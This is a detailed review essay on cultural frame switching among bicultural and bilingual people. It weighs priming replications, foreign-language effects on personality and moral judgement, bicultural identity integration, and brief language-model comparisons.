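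In a second study, Wang and colleagues found an effect of 1.06 standard deviations among 272 mainland Chinese students, and concluded that young people there are now bicultural. Only 8.5% of these students had studied abroad. If the finding is sound, American films and brands may be enough to make American icons effective as primes, without the immersion that the strict definition of biculturalism suggests.

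Their most useful contribution is a third study, of 258 mainland adults aged 43 to 70, all born before China began opening its economy in 1978. The researchers chose them as a negative control, a group that should not respond if the theory is right. They needed one because other features of the pictures, such as how busy they look, might affect anyone. The icons had no significant effect on the older adults, and the effect differed significantly between the generations. Still, the estimate for the older group was 0.27, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.66, so an effect as large as the one in 1997 remains possible. The older adults also had less education, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that older people may simply be less sensitive to priming.

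Another result makes the "frame" interpretation harder to accept. The researchers also measured dialectical self-concept, or how far people see themselves as changeable and contradictory. Psychologists usually find more of this in East Asia than in the West, so American icons should have reduced it. Among the mainland students, they instead raised it by 0.42 standard deviations compared with Chinese icons. Wang and colleagues suggest that American icons reminded the students of contradictions in their own lives. That may be true, but switching on a whole American frame should have moved both measures in the American direction. The self-concept scale was unreliable, so this is weak evidence either way.

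Wang and colleagues summarise a study by Martin and Shao (2016), which found that people raised in two cultures from early on gave the same kind of explanation whatever the prime, while people who met their second culture later changed theirs with the prime. Wang and colleagues suspect that Hong Kong people belong to the first group. If so, we would expect the icons to have no effect there, which leaves the positive result from 1997 unexplained.

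### Other ways of priming a culture

Some evidence for priming comes from tasks that don't use pictures of fish. In *Biculturals' Flexible Identity Affects the Retrieval of Autobiographical Memories* (Lee, 2019), 71 Asian Americans described a recent memory, went through a priming procedure that stressed either their Asian or their American side, and then described another memory. The two groups' memories did not differ significantly before priming. Afterwards, those primed as American recalled more memories focused on themselves, while those primed as Asian recalled more about relationships. The study reproduced six of the eight effects in a 2008 experiment by Wang.

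The measurement before the prime is a strength because it makes it less likely that the groups differed from the start. But the sample was small, and the eight effects all came from the same people's memories, so they aren't eight separate tests. The finding is also less surprising than the one about fish. Someone thinking of herself as Asian may well remember a family dinner first, because that is where she feels most Asian, even if she interprets the dinner the same way she would on another day.

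In *Self-construal priming does not shift self-descriptions, value endorsement, or social obligation judgment*, Wu tested the idea that anyone, bicultural or not, can shift between individual and collective thinking. Wu repeated a 1999 study by Gardner, Gabriel and Lee with 468 participants in Shenzhen and preregistered the analysis. Some participants read about a general who chose a warrior either to benefit his family or because the man was best for the job. Others circled words for "I" or "we" in an essay. They all then described themselves, rated values and judged a woman who refused to help a friend because she was absorbed in a book.

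Neither prime changed any of the three outcomes, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect over the effects in the original study. Wu concludes that culture works more through habit than through what a cue makes temporarily accessible. The results count more against Oyserman's situated-cognition account than against Hong and colleagues' work, since Wu used no cultural icons and did not select biculturals. But they also mean that if icons don't reliably shift people, pronoun primes can't serve as fallback evidence for cultural priming.

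However, Aydinli and Bender cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Oyserman and Lee as evidence that priming individualism or collectivism can reproduce differences between cultures. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which makes the estimate more precise but not less biased. If failed experiments stay unpublished, the average of the published ones will be too high however many there are. The six Hong Kong experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers preregistered them and published them together despite the null results.

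Tierney and colleagues recommend that replications test rival theories against each other, so that we learn more from a failure than that one idea was wrong. A replication using cultural icons could preregister what each theory predicts for biculturals and for people from the same city who know the second culture only from films. The groups should be similar in age and education, unlike those Wang and colleagues compared.

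### Which claims depend on the icons?

There is now much more evidence against than for the claim that seeing a few cultural icons can change how Hong Kong people explain an ambiguous event. This also weakens the broader claim that brief cues switch biculturals between cultural frames, because the Hong Kong studies were its best-known support. Immigrants and other biculturals might still respond differently.

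Differences between countries do not depend on priming. Wang and colleagues report that a 2024 replication by Cao and colleagues found differences between American and Chinese explanations similar to those Morris and Peng found. The six experiments also don't cast doubt on the ordinary observation that people behave differently at home and at work. A family dinner provides much more than a symbol, including a language, familiar routines and relatives who will object to odd behavior.

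For the same reason, a family dinner can't replace the fish experiments as evidence. A man may defer to his father at the table because his father is watching, while privately seeing the situation as he would at the office. The icon studies were valuable because they seemed to show a change in interpretation when participants had no relatives in the room and nothing to gain by agreeing with anyone.

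In Experiment 4, participants who chose to answer in Chinese gave ratings 1.55 points less internal than those who chose English, a wider gap than the icons produced in 1997. This difference is suggestive, but because participants picked the language themselves, those who preferred Chinese may have thought differently about the fish whichever language they used.

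## What changes when bilinguals change language?

Researchers can prevent participants' language preferences from affecting the comparison by assigning the language at random or testing each person in both. Language is also a stronger cue than a picture of Mickey Mouse, because it is present throughout the task. But changing the language, unlike showing a picture, changes the question's wording, the effort of answering it and often the person participants seem to be talking to.

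In the best-known example, from the 1960s, Susan Ervin had Japanese American women complete the same sentences in Japanese and English. *Bicultural bilinguals*, a review whose first author is Silvia Purpuri, quotes two endings to "When my wishes conflict with my family". The Japanese one was "it is a time of great unhappiness" and the English one was "I do what I want". A single quoted example doesn't show how large or common such shifts are.

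### Values and self-descriptions

In a 1983 study, the psychologist Michael Bond surveyed bilinguals in Hong Kong about their values, some in Chinese and some in English, and the values they reported depended partly on the language. This result is hard to interpret on its own, because a survey of values measures what people are willing to say they value.

In *Language and the Bicultural Self*, Ross, Xun and Wilson (2002) randomly assigned Chinese-born students in Canada to describe themselves in Chinese or English, and compared them with Canadian-born students of Chinese and European descent, who all wrote in English. The students writing in Chinese made more statements about themselves as members of groups, scored lower on a self-esteem scale and agreed more with Chinese cultural views than the other students did. They also made roughly equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable statements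 about themselves, while the others' statements were mostly favourable.

The Chinese-born students who wrote in English therefore looked much like students born in Canada. But no Canadian-born students wrote in Chinese, so we can't tell whether writing in Chinese makes anyone sound more modest. Conventions about modesty differ between languages, and a student can follow them while knowing her own strengths.

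Lee, Oyserman and Bond (2010) similarly report in *Am I doing better than you?* that people compare themselves with others more or less favourably depending on whether they are asked in English or Chinese. They treat language as a prime for a cultural mindset, consistent with Oyserman's situated-cognition account.

### Personality

In *Do bilinguals have two personalities?*, Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and colleagues (2006) first compared monolinguals in the United States and Mexico to predict which way bilinguals would shift. They then tested three samples of Spanish-English bilinguals. According to Scientific American's *Two Languages, Two Minds*, the 225 bilinguals came from both countries and were more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious when they answered in English. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that English-speaking monolinguals also tended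 to score higher on these traits.

Deriving the prediction from monolinguals is a strength because it kept the researchers from choosing a cultural stereotype afterwards to fit their results. It is harder to tell whether the bilinguals' personalities changed or only their descriptions of them. To rate how outgoing she is, someone has to compare herself with other people. She may think of her Mexican relatives when answering in Spanish and her American colleagues when answering in English. If her relatives are more outgoing than her colleagues, she will rate herself lower in Spanish even though she is equally outgoing in both languages. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect. Her two answers would then be compatible because each compares her with a different group.

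Luna, Ringberg and Peracchio (2008) asked whether language affects only bilinguals who are also bicultural. *Language and personality*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes their three studies of Hispanic American women. In the first, 14 women rated themselves from 1 to 7 in Spanish and English, six months apart, on traits the researchers classed as self-sufficient or dependent on others. Their self-sufficiency scores minus their dependence scores were 0.35 points higher in Spanish.

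The third study divided 93 bilingual women into three groups, according to whether their habits were mainly Hispanic, mainly Anglo or a mixture.

| Group | Self-sufficiency minus dependence, in Spanish | In English | Assertiveness (out of 7), in Spanish | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicultural | 0.16 | −0.48 | 5.55 | 4.91 |
| Mainly Anglo | −0.40 | −0.70 | 4.92 | 4.94 |
| Mainly Hispanic | −0.80 | −0.35 | 4.61 | 4.84 |

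Only the bicultural women changed significantly with the language. The contrast between the groups is fairly clear on assertiveness but less clear on the first measure. There, the mainly Anglo women moved about half as far as the bicultural women in the same direction, and the mainly Hispanic women moved about two thirds as far in the opposite direction. The researchers also began each session with a separate task meant to activate the appropriate frame, so language was not the only cue.

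The direction of the shift is a bigger problem. Bicultural women described themselves as more self-sufficient and assertive in Spanish than in English, against the usual stereotype. Luna and colleagues argue that this is because Hispanic women have become more independent while Anglo women have returned to more traditional roles. If so, in the study's other two groups, the mainly Hispanic women answering in Spanish should have been more assertive than the mainly Anglo women answering in English, but they were less assertive (4.61 against 4.94). These groups are an imperfect guide to either culture, because all the women were bilinguals living in the United States. Still, the bicultural women's shift is the opposite of the difference between the other two groups, and we would expect the two to match if the bicultural women were moving from one culture's frame to the other's.

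According to Language Log, the researchers' conclusion is persuasive overall, but the interview setting may have affected the results. In the first study, three men aged 25 to 35 interviewed the women at a university. A Hispanic woman might want to appear independent to a young man speaking Spanish for reasons that have little to do with her beliefs about women.

### Reasoning

Some tasks give people less reason to manage the impression they make. In one, people choose which two of three words belong together. Given *seagull*, *squirrel* and *tree*, they can pair the seagull with the squirrel because both are animals, or the squirrel with the tree because squirrels live in trees. In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) gave such triads to European Americans and to Chinese bilinguals from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore.

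The Chinese bilinguals chose by relationship more often than the Americans did, even when they took the test in English. Participants from mainland China and Taiwan did so more often in Chinese than in English, while those from Hong Kong and Singapore did so equally often in both languages.

Ji and colleagues had predicted this pattern from an older distinction between two kinds of bilingual. Compound bilinguals store a word and its translation under one shared meaning, while coordinate bilinguals have a separate meaning for each. People who learn both languages as children in the same setting are more likely to be compound bilinguals. Children in Hong Kong typically started English at about three, and 80% of the secondary schools there taught mainly in English. In mainland China and Taiwan, pupils usually began English after elementary school and seldom used it outside class.

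This is awkward for Hong and colleagues' theory, whose standard example of biculturals is Hong Kong students. If people can switch frames because they have internalised two cultures, the participants from Hong Kong should have shifted at least as much as those from the mainland. One could reply that people who grow up with both cultures blend them, as Martin and Shao's results suggest, but that would make Hong Kong a poor place to look for frame switching.

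Chen, Chung-Fat-Yim and Marian (2022), in *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals*, tested how bilinguals perceive emotion rather than what opinions they express. They showed faces and played voices to 41 bilinguals who had spent an average of 19 years in China and nearly five in Western countries. The voices spoke nonsense sentences that sounded like Mandarin or English. Participants named the emotion in the voice while ignoring the face, or the emotion in the face while ignoring the voice. When the faces were Caucasian and the speech sounded English, an irrelevant face misled them more than an irrelevant voice did. When the faces were Asian and the speech sounded Mandarin, there was no difference.

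Earlier studies found that faces distract Westerners more and voices distract East Asians more, so this result partly fits what frame switching predicts. Nonsense speech also has no meaning for a translator to distort, and participants chose from the same English list of emotions throughout. But the faces changed along with the language, so either could have caused the result. The researchers matched the two sets of recordings and photographs for intensity and how easily people recognised them, but without monolingual comparison groups, we can't rule out that the Caucasian faces were simply more distracting.

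### Risk and moral choices in a foreign language

People's answers also change in a foreign language when no second culture seems to be involved. Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) called this the foreign-language effect. They used a classic problem in which 600,000 people have a deadly disease. One medicine will save 200,000 of them, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People usually prefer the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Participants showed this inconsistency in their native language but mostly did not in a foreign one.

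In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa and colleagues (2014) gave participants the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a tram from killing five people is to push a large man into its path. More participants were willing to push him when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. Philosophers call pushing him the utilitarian choice because it saves the most lives. The language made little difference when participants only had to pull a switch that would divert the tram towards one person.

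*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 independent samples totalling 9,672 participants. On average, people were 0.23 standard deviations more utilitarian in a foreign language. The effect was 0.32 in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge. If 20% of people would push the man in their native language, an effect of that size means about 31% would in a foreign one. In impersonal dilemmas and everyday moral stories, the average effects were 0.11 and 0.12, and neither was statistically significant. The effect in impersonal dilemmas was 0.27 when people answered on a graded scale, but 0.05 when they could only say yes or no.

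So the effect seems real but small, and narrower than the phrase "thinking in a foreign language" suggests. These averages may also be too high because null results went unpublished.

The usual explanation is that a language learned later carries less emotion. *Bicultural bilinguals* quotes the writer M. J. Fitzgerald, who grew up in Italy. She says the word "candy" does nothing to her taste buds, while *caramella* brings back the crunch of the sweet. The same review cites evidence that people recall an event in more detail and with more feeling in the language they were using when it happened. Pushing a man off a bridge might therefore seem less horrible when it is described in words first learned from a textbook.

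If this is right, the effect should weaken as people become more comfortable in the second language. In their meta-analysis *Not all bilinguals are the same*, Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022) confirm the effect for footbridge dilemmas and find fewer utilitarian choices among more proficient speakers. They suggest that emotional attachment to the language explains this better than comprehension does. However, *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, a later systematic review of 57 studies by Teitelbaum Dorfman and Barttfeld, concludes that proficiency rarely makes a difference. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* raises a further difficulty by citing a 2015 study by Geipel and colleagues, in which a foreign language reduced distress but the reduction did not explain the change in moral choices. On the citing paper's account, the language changes which reasons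 and norms come readily to mind.

### Four explanations of a language shift

A bilingual's answers might shift when she changes language because the language activates a second cultural frame, or because the translated questions don't mean quite the same thing. She might also be adjusting to whoever she thinks is listening, or one of the languages may carry less emotion or take more effort. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

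Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same test in both languages to biculturals and to people who learned their second language only at school. The table shows what each explanation predicts for Chinese and English.

| Explanation | Chinese-American biculturals | Chinese people who learned English at school | Americans who learned Chinese at school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second cultural frame | more typically American answers in English | little or no shift | little or no shift |
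| Translation | a shift between the two versions | the same shift | the same shift |
| Audience | a shift only if the presumed audience changes | the same | the same |
| Less emotion or more effort | little shift if equally at home in both languages | English moves answers in one direction | Chinese moves answers in that direction |

The last column is the most useful, and studies of frame switching usually leave it out. If Chinese students make less emotional judgements in English than in Chinese, the cause could be American culture or the use of a second language. If Americans also make less emotional judgements in Chinese than in English, using a second language is the better explanation. Keysar and colleagues found the foreign-language effect in English speakers using Japanese and in Korean speakers using English, so the effect doesn't depend on which culture the foreign language comes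 from.

Translation can distort a questionnaire's results without researchers noticing. They normally check for errors by back-translation, in which a second translator turns the questionnaire back into the original language. Ji and colleagues point out that the English word "pride" has two common Chinese translations, *jiao'ao*, which usually sounds negative, and *zihao*, which sounds positive. Both translate back as "pride", so the check would not reveal which was used, although people would probably claim more *zihao* than *jiao'ao*. According to The Psychologist, careful analysis ruled out translation as the cause of the personality differences in the 2006 study. Translation is also unlikely to explain the categorisation results, because awkward translations should have affected participants from Hong Kong and Singapore too.

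Psychologists describe two ways bilinguals adjust to an audience. In cultural accommodation, they give answers that suit the people whose language they are using. In ethnic affirmation, the foreign language reminds them of their own group, and they answer as more typical members of it. Yang and Bond (1980) reported ethnic affirmation among Chinese bilinguals, whose answers to a questionnaire were more Chinese when it was in English than when it was in Chinese. Because accommodation and affirmation together can explain a shift in either direction, they are informative only if researchers predict beforehand which bilinguals will show which pattern.

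Bilinguals in Hong Kong have changed their behaviour and their ratings of their own competence in response to an interviewer's ethnicity as well as the language, which is direct evidence that the listener matters. Researchers can separate the two effects by having Chinese and Western interviewers each use both languages. They can also use private bets, since someone who is only being polite to a listener has no reason to lose money over it.

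*Bicultural bilinguals* concludes that research has not shown that each language in a bilingual's mind has its own framework of norms and values. It suggests that a change of language more plausibly has its effect by changing the mental context, for example by bringing back memories of the times when the person used that language. One of Luna and colleagues' participants, speaking Spanish, described a woman in an advertisement as strong and fond of the outdoors. Six months later, in English, she described the same woman as uptight and "trying to survive". English may have activated an Anglo idea of womanhood, or, as a reader of the blog suggested, the participant may have spoken English at work and Spanish on holiday.

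Both versions of this story rely on accessibility, but they differ in what the woman retrieves. If she retrieves a general assumption about women, she may be switching between two outlooks. If she retrieves memories of tiring days at the office, she has one outlook and is drawing on different evidence. A researcher could distinguish the two by studying women who work in Spanish and speak English with their friends. The shift should keep its direction if they are retrieving a general assumption, but reverse if they are retrieving memories.

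Studies support the weak claim that language can affect how bilinguals describe themselves and, in some groups, how they sort things. None of the studies described here included the groups needed to show that a cultural frame caused these effects. The shifts are also partial. Even in English, for example, the Chinese bilinguals still chose by relationship more than Americans did, whereas a complete switch of worldview should have brought their choices closer to the Americans'.

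### The same tests on language models

Researchers have also tried the cultural tests on large language models. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that OpenAI's GPT gave answers more focused on relationships and context in Chinese than in English, and according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Baidu's ERNIE did the same. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tested eight models with new, longer question sets and found almost no overall effect of language. However, their attribution test told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person", which could have hidden a difference. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, had mixed results with GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, neither of them current. Chinese prompts lowered individual attribution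 by 0.23 standard deviations and raised collective attribution by 0.34, but made no difference to categorisation. The models also mentioned more objects in a scene when the prompt was in English, the reverse of the human pattern. Translation may account for some of these shifts, since *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that translating image descriptions changed the balance between "holistic" and "analytic" ones by 13.21% on average. Where the shifts are real, they show that a system can answer differently in two languages without having grown up in either culture, because its training texts differ between them. Shifting answers are therefore weak evidence that a speaker holds two worldviews. But the models' results don't show that bilinguals lack them, because a person and a model can give the same pattern of answers for different reasons.

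## Why do some biculturals follow a cultural cue while others react against it?

Biculturals can respond to the same cue in opposite ways, and an average can hide this difference. In three studies reported in 2002, Benet-Martínez, Leu, Lee and Morris showed cultural cues to Chinese Americans and had them explain social events. Participants who saw their two cultural identities as compatible gave more external explanations after Chinese cues and more internal ones after American cues. Participants who saw their identities as opposed did the reverse. The pattern did not appear when the cues had nothing to do with culture, so the second group were not simply contradicting whatever they had just seen.

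Psychologists call a shift towards the cued culture an assimilative response and a shift away from it a contrastive response. Benet-Martínez and Haritatos illustrate the contrastive response with a Philip Roth novel whose hero feels particularly Jewish in the American Midwest and conspicuously American in Israel.

If people do split in this way, a failed priming experiment is harder to interpret. Suppose a share p of the participants shift towards the cue by d standard deviations and everyone else shifts equally far away from it. The average effect is then (2p − 1)d, which is zero when the sample is evenly divided, however strongly each person responds. A split also makes large average effects harder to believe. Wang and colleagues reported an effect of 1.06 standard deviations among mainland Chinese students. If a quarter of those students had reacted against the icons, each student would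 have had to shift by more than two standard deviations, which is a lot to expect from a few pictures.

### Measuring whether two cultures feel compatible

In the 2002 studies, the researchers measured bicultural identity integration (BII) by asking participants to rate a single paragraph from 1 (definitely not true) to 8 (definitely true). The paragraph described someone who "keeps American and Chinese cultures separate and feels conflicted about these two cultures", is mostly just a Chinese person living in America, and feels caught between the two cultures. Participants who agreed with it counted as low in BII.

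Benet-Martínez and Haritatos later pointed out that this paragraph mixes distance between the cultures with conflict between them. A woman who speaks Cantonese with her parents and English at work, and has never felt torn, can't answer it properly because she agrees that she keeps the cultures separate but not that she feels conflicted. The researchers had also tried a paragraph about compatible cultures, but the ratings were lopsided, perhaps because people like to describe themselves as well integrated.

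Participants low in BII also tended to speak less English and identify less with American culture, although they had spent about as long in the United States as the others. The paragraph may therefore have partly measured how strongly participants felt American. This could explain a weak response to American icons, but not why people would react against both kinds of icon.

In 2005, Benet-Martínez and Haritatos replaced the paragraph with eight statements, four about distance and four about conflict, and gave them to 133 first-generation Chinese Americans in a Midwestern college town. Answers to the two sets were largely unrelated. Huynh and colleagues call the two components blendedness (the opposite of distance) and harmony (the opposite of conflict), and note that a person can be high or low in either one. The table combines their summary of later research with the 2005 results.

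| | Blendedness | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| A typical high scorer | feels part of a combined culture | does not feel trapped between the cultures |
| Low scores go with | less openness to new experiences, culturally isolated surroundings, language barriers | neuroticism, perceived discrimination, strained relations with other groups, language barriers |
| Relation to depression and anxiety | weak or none | high scorers report less of both |
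| Other findings | high scorers see more overlap between themselves, a typical Latino and a typical American | high scorers feel more positive about their ethnic group |

The first scales were not very reliable. Their internal consistency (how well the items agree with each other, with a maximum of 1) was 0.69 for blendedness and 0.74 for harmony. In 2009, Huynh developed a 19-item version with more than 1,000 bicultural students and raised these figures to 0.86 and 0.81. Students who took it twice, about a week apart, gave fairly similar answers, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.78.

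In Huynh's sample, blendedness and harmony correlated at 0.36, or about 0.43 after correcting for measurement error. They are therefore related but distinct, and a single BII score will often not show which one is responsible for a result.

Harmony scores are also a limited guide to how a person has dealt with two cultures. Huynh and colleagues describe a study of Vietnamese Americans in which people who endorsed only one culture's values, such as American ones, perceived more harmony than people who endorsed both. Someone with only one set of values has nothing to reconcile, but may get the same harmony score as someone who has spent years working out when family duty should override personal choice.

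BII therefore measures felt integration, the sense that two frameworks fit together, rather than reasoned integration, in which a person reaches a single judgement by drawing on both frameworks and explains how they relate. Most of the statements concern how people see themselves, such as whether they feel like a mixture of Asian and American. None requires a person to decide a case where the two frameworks lead to different answers.

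Felt integration can also change within minutes, even though the values and customs of the two cultures remain as far apart as before. In *The Malleability of Bicultural Identity Integration (BII)* (Cheng and Lee, 2013), 174 second-generation Asian American students recalled ten good experiences of being bicultural, ten bad ones or none, and then completed the eight-item scale. Those who had recalled good experiences scored higher than those who had recalled bad ones, by about 0.65 standard deviations on the distance items and 0.40 on the conflict items.

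To test whether any good or bad memory would have the same effect, Cheng and Lee asked 61 other Asian Americans to recall good or bad experiences of being online. These memories made no detectable difference. But a study of that size would miss an effect of 0.40 about two-thirds of the time, and the participants were older and came from a different source.

If participants in a priming study complete the BII scale after seeing the icons, the icons may affect their BII as well as their explanations. Researchers who want to predict a person's response from BII therefore need to measure it beforehand, preferably on another day.

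### Resistance, tone and motive

Benet-Martínez and Haritatos explain contrastive responses as "reactance", or resistance to the expectations in a situation. A Chinese American who feels torn between her cultures might see a picture of the Great Wall as a reminder of how she is supposed to think, and push back. This is easier to believe of Roth's hero, who is surrounded by people with expectations of him, than of a participant explaining an ambiguous event for a researcher. Nobody has told the participant what the Chinese explanation would be, so she would have to recall it herself, perhaps without noticing, and then move away from it.

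A contrastive response would therefore also be evidence that a person has learned the cued culture's assumptions. Someone who had never learned them might give an answer that differs from the culture's, but couldn't consistently give the opposite one.

The contrastive response may not require resistance to the cue. People who notice that something might be influencing them sometimes overcorrect, and biculturals who are alert to tensions between their cultures might be more likely to notice the theme of the pictures. Deliberate correction takes effort, so if this explanation is right, giving participants a second task that occupies their attention should shrink or eliminate the contrastive response.

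Whether biculturals follow a cue or react against it seems to depend on the cue's tone as well as on how compatible they feel their two cultural identities are (BII). *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Cultural Frame Switching* (Cheng, Lee and Benet-Martinez, 2006) found that biculturals high in BII moved towards the cued culture after positive cues and away from it after negative ones. Those low in BII did the reverse.

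Cheng and Lee suggest that people follow cues that match their experience. Biculturals high in BII report less discrimination and better feelings about both cultures, so a flattering stereotype seems familiar to them. Someone who has often faced prejudice may find an unflattering stereotype more familiar and a flattering one unconvincing.

This finding fits poorly with the resistance explanation. A negative cue should provoke at least as much resistance as a positive one, yet the participants low in BII moved towards the culture after negative cues. The explanation from experience fits this finding better, and it also fits the 2002 results if participants saw the icons as positive, as many people would see the Statue of Liberty. But the pattern depends on the combination of which culture the cue represents, whether the cue is positive, and the participant's BII. Researchers need large samples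 to establish a pattern like that, and without preregistration they can test many combinations and find one by chance.

Zou, Morris and Benet-Martínez proposed a third explanation in 2008, based on people's motives to identify with a culture or distance themselves from it. A man who left a strict home town might want to be more American and less Chinese. If such motives guide his responses, he should follow American cues and react against Chinese ones. BII can't represent this case because it gives him one score for the relation between the cultures, so it predicts he will follow both sets of cues or resist both. Researchers could compare the explanations by separately measuring how people feel about each culture. If this explanation is right, a person's feelings about China should predict the response to Chinese icons better than BII does.

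Later experiments measured loyalty instead of explanations. In *Divided loyalties* (2020), Cheng, Hanek, Odom and Lee studied which of two competing groups biculturals favoured when each group represented one of their identities. After seeing a cue for one group, Flemish-Belgian biculturals low in BII favoured the other. Asian Americans low in BII did the same, but only after positive cues.

The researchers interpret this as resistance to cues that threaten the self. Oddly, though, the effect among Asian Americans depended on the cue being positive. They might have felt that a flattering picture of one culture put pressure on them to live up to it, or they might just have been restoring a balance between the two cultures. A mother who hears a guest praise one of her children may praise the other without resenting the compliment. Favouring a group is also different from interpreting events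 as its members do, since a person can cheer for Belgium without explaining behaviour the way Belgians might.

The researchers call these studies quasi-experiments because they could choose the cues but not the participants' BII. The 2002 studies had the same limitation. People low in BII may also differ from others in neuroticism, English or experience of discrimination, and any of these could explain a contrastive response. Researchers could randomly assign participants to have their BII raised or lowered with Cheng and Lee's memory task before seeing the icons. This would not isolate BII completely, because recalling good experiences also made students prouder of being Asian American than recalling bad ones did.

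### Has anyone independently replicated the reversal?

The 2002, 2006, 2008 and 2020 studies all have at least one author from the original team, so none of them is an independent replication. They also rely on cultural priming, which failed in six large preregistered experiments in Hong Kong. Those failures don't refute the reversal, since a sample split evenly between people who follow the cue and people who react against it would show no average effect. But such a split is only a possibility unless researchers measure BII and find that it predicts how each person responds.

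A good test for a full reversal would not need an unusually large sample. If half the participants shift towards the cue and half shift equally far away from it, the difference between the two halves is twice the effect in either one. This makes up for the extra uncertainty in comparing subgroups, so a study the size of one of the Hong Kong experiments would be about as likely to detect a full reversal as an ordinary priming effect in which each person shifts by the same amount. The study would need a larger sample if people low in BII only responded less to the cue instead of reacting against it.

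Until someone runs such a test, the claim that BII determines the direction of frame switching is a plausible hypothesis with evidence from one network of researchers. The findings about harmony and mood are more reliable because they don't depend on icons, but they are mostly correlations. Harmony may protect people from depression, but depressed people may also see more conflict in their lives, including between their cultures.

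### What switching costs

Switching between cultures might be useful, tiring or both. In *The impact of cultural frame switching on wellbeing*, Garcha, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 studies with 2,657 participants and found that results differed sharply by method. All eight studies that used interviews, focus groups or open-ended answers reported benefits, and five also reported conflict over identity. The five studies with quantitative results found only negative effects.

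The interviews show why people switch despite the drawbacks. An executive with an Indian background who moved from the United States to Malaysia said adjusting to work there was easy because "I just switched on my Indian button". Others switched to stay close to their families or to get along with colleagues. But an Indigenous Australian employee described putting on a "White" hat at work as acting, and a genetic counselling student could not solve her problem by switching because two sets of expectations applied in the same conversation. She had to discuss cancer with an older patient from her own background, but respecting the patient as an elder meant not mentioning such things.

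In three of the quantitative studies, researchers correlated how much people said they alternated between cultures with measures of wellbeing.

| Sample | Measure | Correlation with switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,143 people from immigrant backgrounds in Canada | low mood | 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| | anxiety | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| | perceived discrimination | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
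| 870 Hispanic Americans | low mood | 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| 143 people of Arab background in New Zealand and Israel | psychological symptoms | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.38 |
| | perceived discrimination | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.44 |
| | life satisfaction | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |

Most of these correlations are small. A correlation of 0.17 means differences in switching account for about 3% of the differences in low mood. The review describes the relation with life satisfaction as significant, but the interval for that estimate includes zero.

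A fourth study, of 21 people in Luxembourg, supposedly found correlations of −0.95 with self-esteem and −0.97 with life satisfaction. These values are not credible because they lie outside the intervals printed next to them, which contain only positive numbers. Garcha and colleagues calculated missing correlations from the means and standard deviations of the two measures, which may have caused the error. Means and standard deviations don't show whether the same people score high on both measures, so a correlation can't be calculated from them alone.

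Even the credible correlations can't show that switching makes people unhappy. Discrimination could both lower someone's mood and lead her to hide one culture in front of the other, or unhappy people may notice their own inconsistency more. Unlike the priming experiments, these studies relied on people's own reports that they alternate between cultures. Such reports describe identity and deliberate behaviour, so the unhappiness may come from the effort of fitting in rather than from any change in how people interpret events.

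West, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit*, came closer to testing cause and effect. They randomly assigned 127 biculturals in the United States and Canada to write about one of three things: a time when they would have behaved differently with their other cultural group, a time when they would have behaved the same, or the difference between their morning and evening routines. Participants then rated how authentic they had felt on a 7-point scale. The average was 4.37 for those who recalled switching, 4.99 for those who recalled not switching and 5.29 for those who wrote about their routines. The switching group's average was 0.52 standard deviations below that of the non-switching group and 0.87 below that of the routine group.

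The questions may account for part of this result. One statement on the authenticity scale was "I felt greatly influenced by other people", and agreeing with it lowered the score. People who have just described changing their behaviour to suit a group will naturally agree. Participants also rated their experiences from memory. West and colleagues cite research in which introverts felt more authentic while acting like extraverts, but remembered feeling less authentic. The biculturals may similarly have judged their memories by the Western belief that authentic people behave consistently.

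The evidence for an effect on wellbeing is weaker. When the researchers combined life satisfaction with social approval, as they had planned, they found no indirect effect of switching through authenticity. They found one on life satisfaction only after analysing the two measures separately.

West and colleagues also studied how other people judge switching. They had 97 White Canadian undergraduates read about Miguel Wong, a Canadian with a Chinese father and a Mexican mother. In one version, he was calm and introverted with Chinese people but energetic and extraverted with Mexicans. In another, he behaved the same with both, and a third did not describe his behaviour. The students rated his authenticity at 4.18 out of 7 when he switched, 6.14 when he did not and 5.23 when his behaviour was not described. Those who saw him as less authentic also tended to see him as less likeable, trustworthy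 and warm.

The largest gap, 2.04 standard deviations, is partly due to wording, because the version in which Miguel did not switch described him as "consistent". Comparing against the version that left out his behaviour is fairer, and still gives a gap of 0.98. Because the students were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the description of switching changed their impressions, at least of someone they had only read about. People who know Miguel might be more forgiving. Observers elsewhere might be too, since West and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese participants thought that a self that adapts to its context is more of a true self, while British, Australian and German participants thought it was less of one.

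*Judging People with Multiple Identities* (2026) reports four preregistered studies on a related question: how observers judge people whose identities appear integrated. Observers saw these people as more competent and, in some of the studies, warmer. But observers can easily misjudge whether someone's identities are integrated. The Canadian students who read that Miguel behaved differently in two groups could not know whether he felt divided.

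## Do people with two frameworks ever reason with both at once?

Biculturals who feel torn between their cultures may describe them in more complex ways than those who feel at ease with both (Benet-Martínez, Lee and Leu, 2006). If so, a person can have felt integration, the sense that two frameworks fit together, without reasoned integration, which means reaching one judgement that draws on both, or the reverse.

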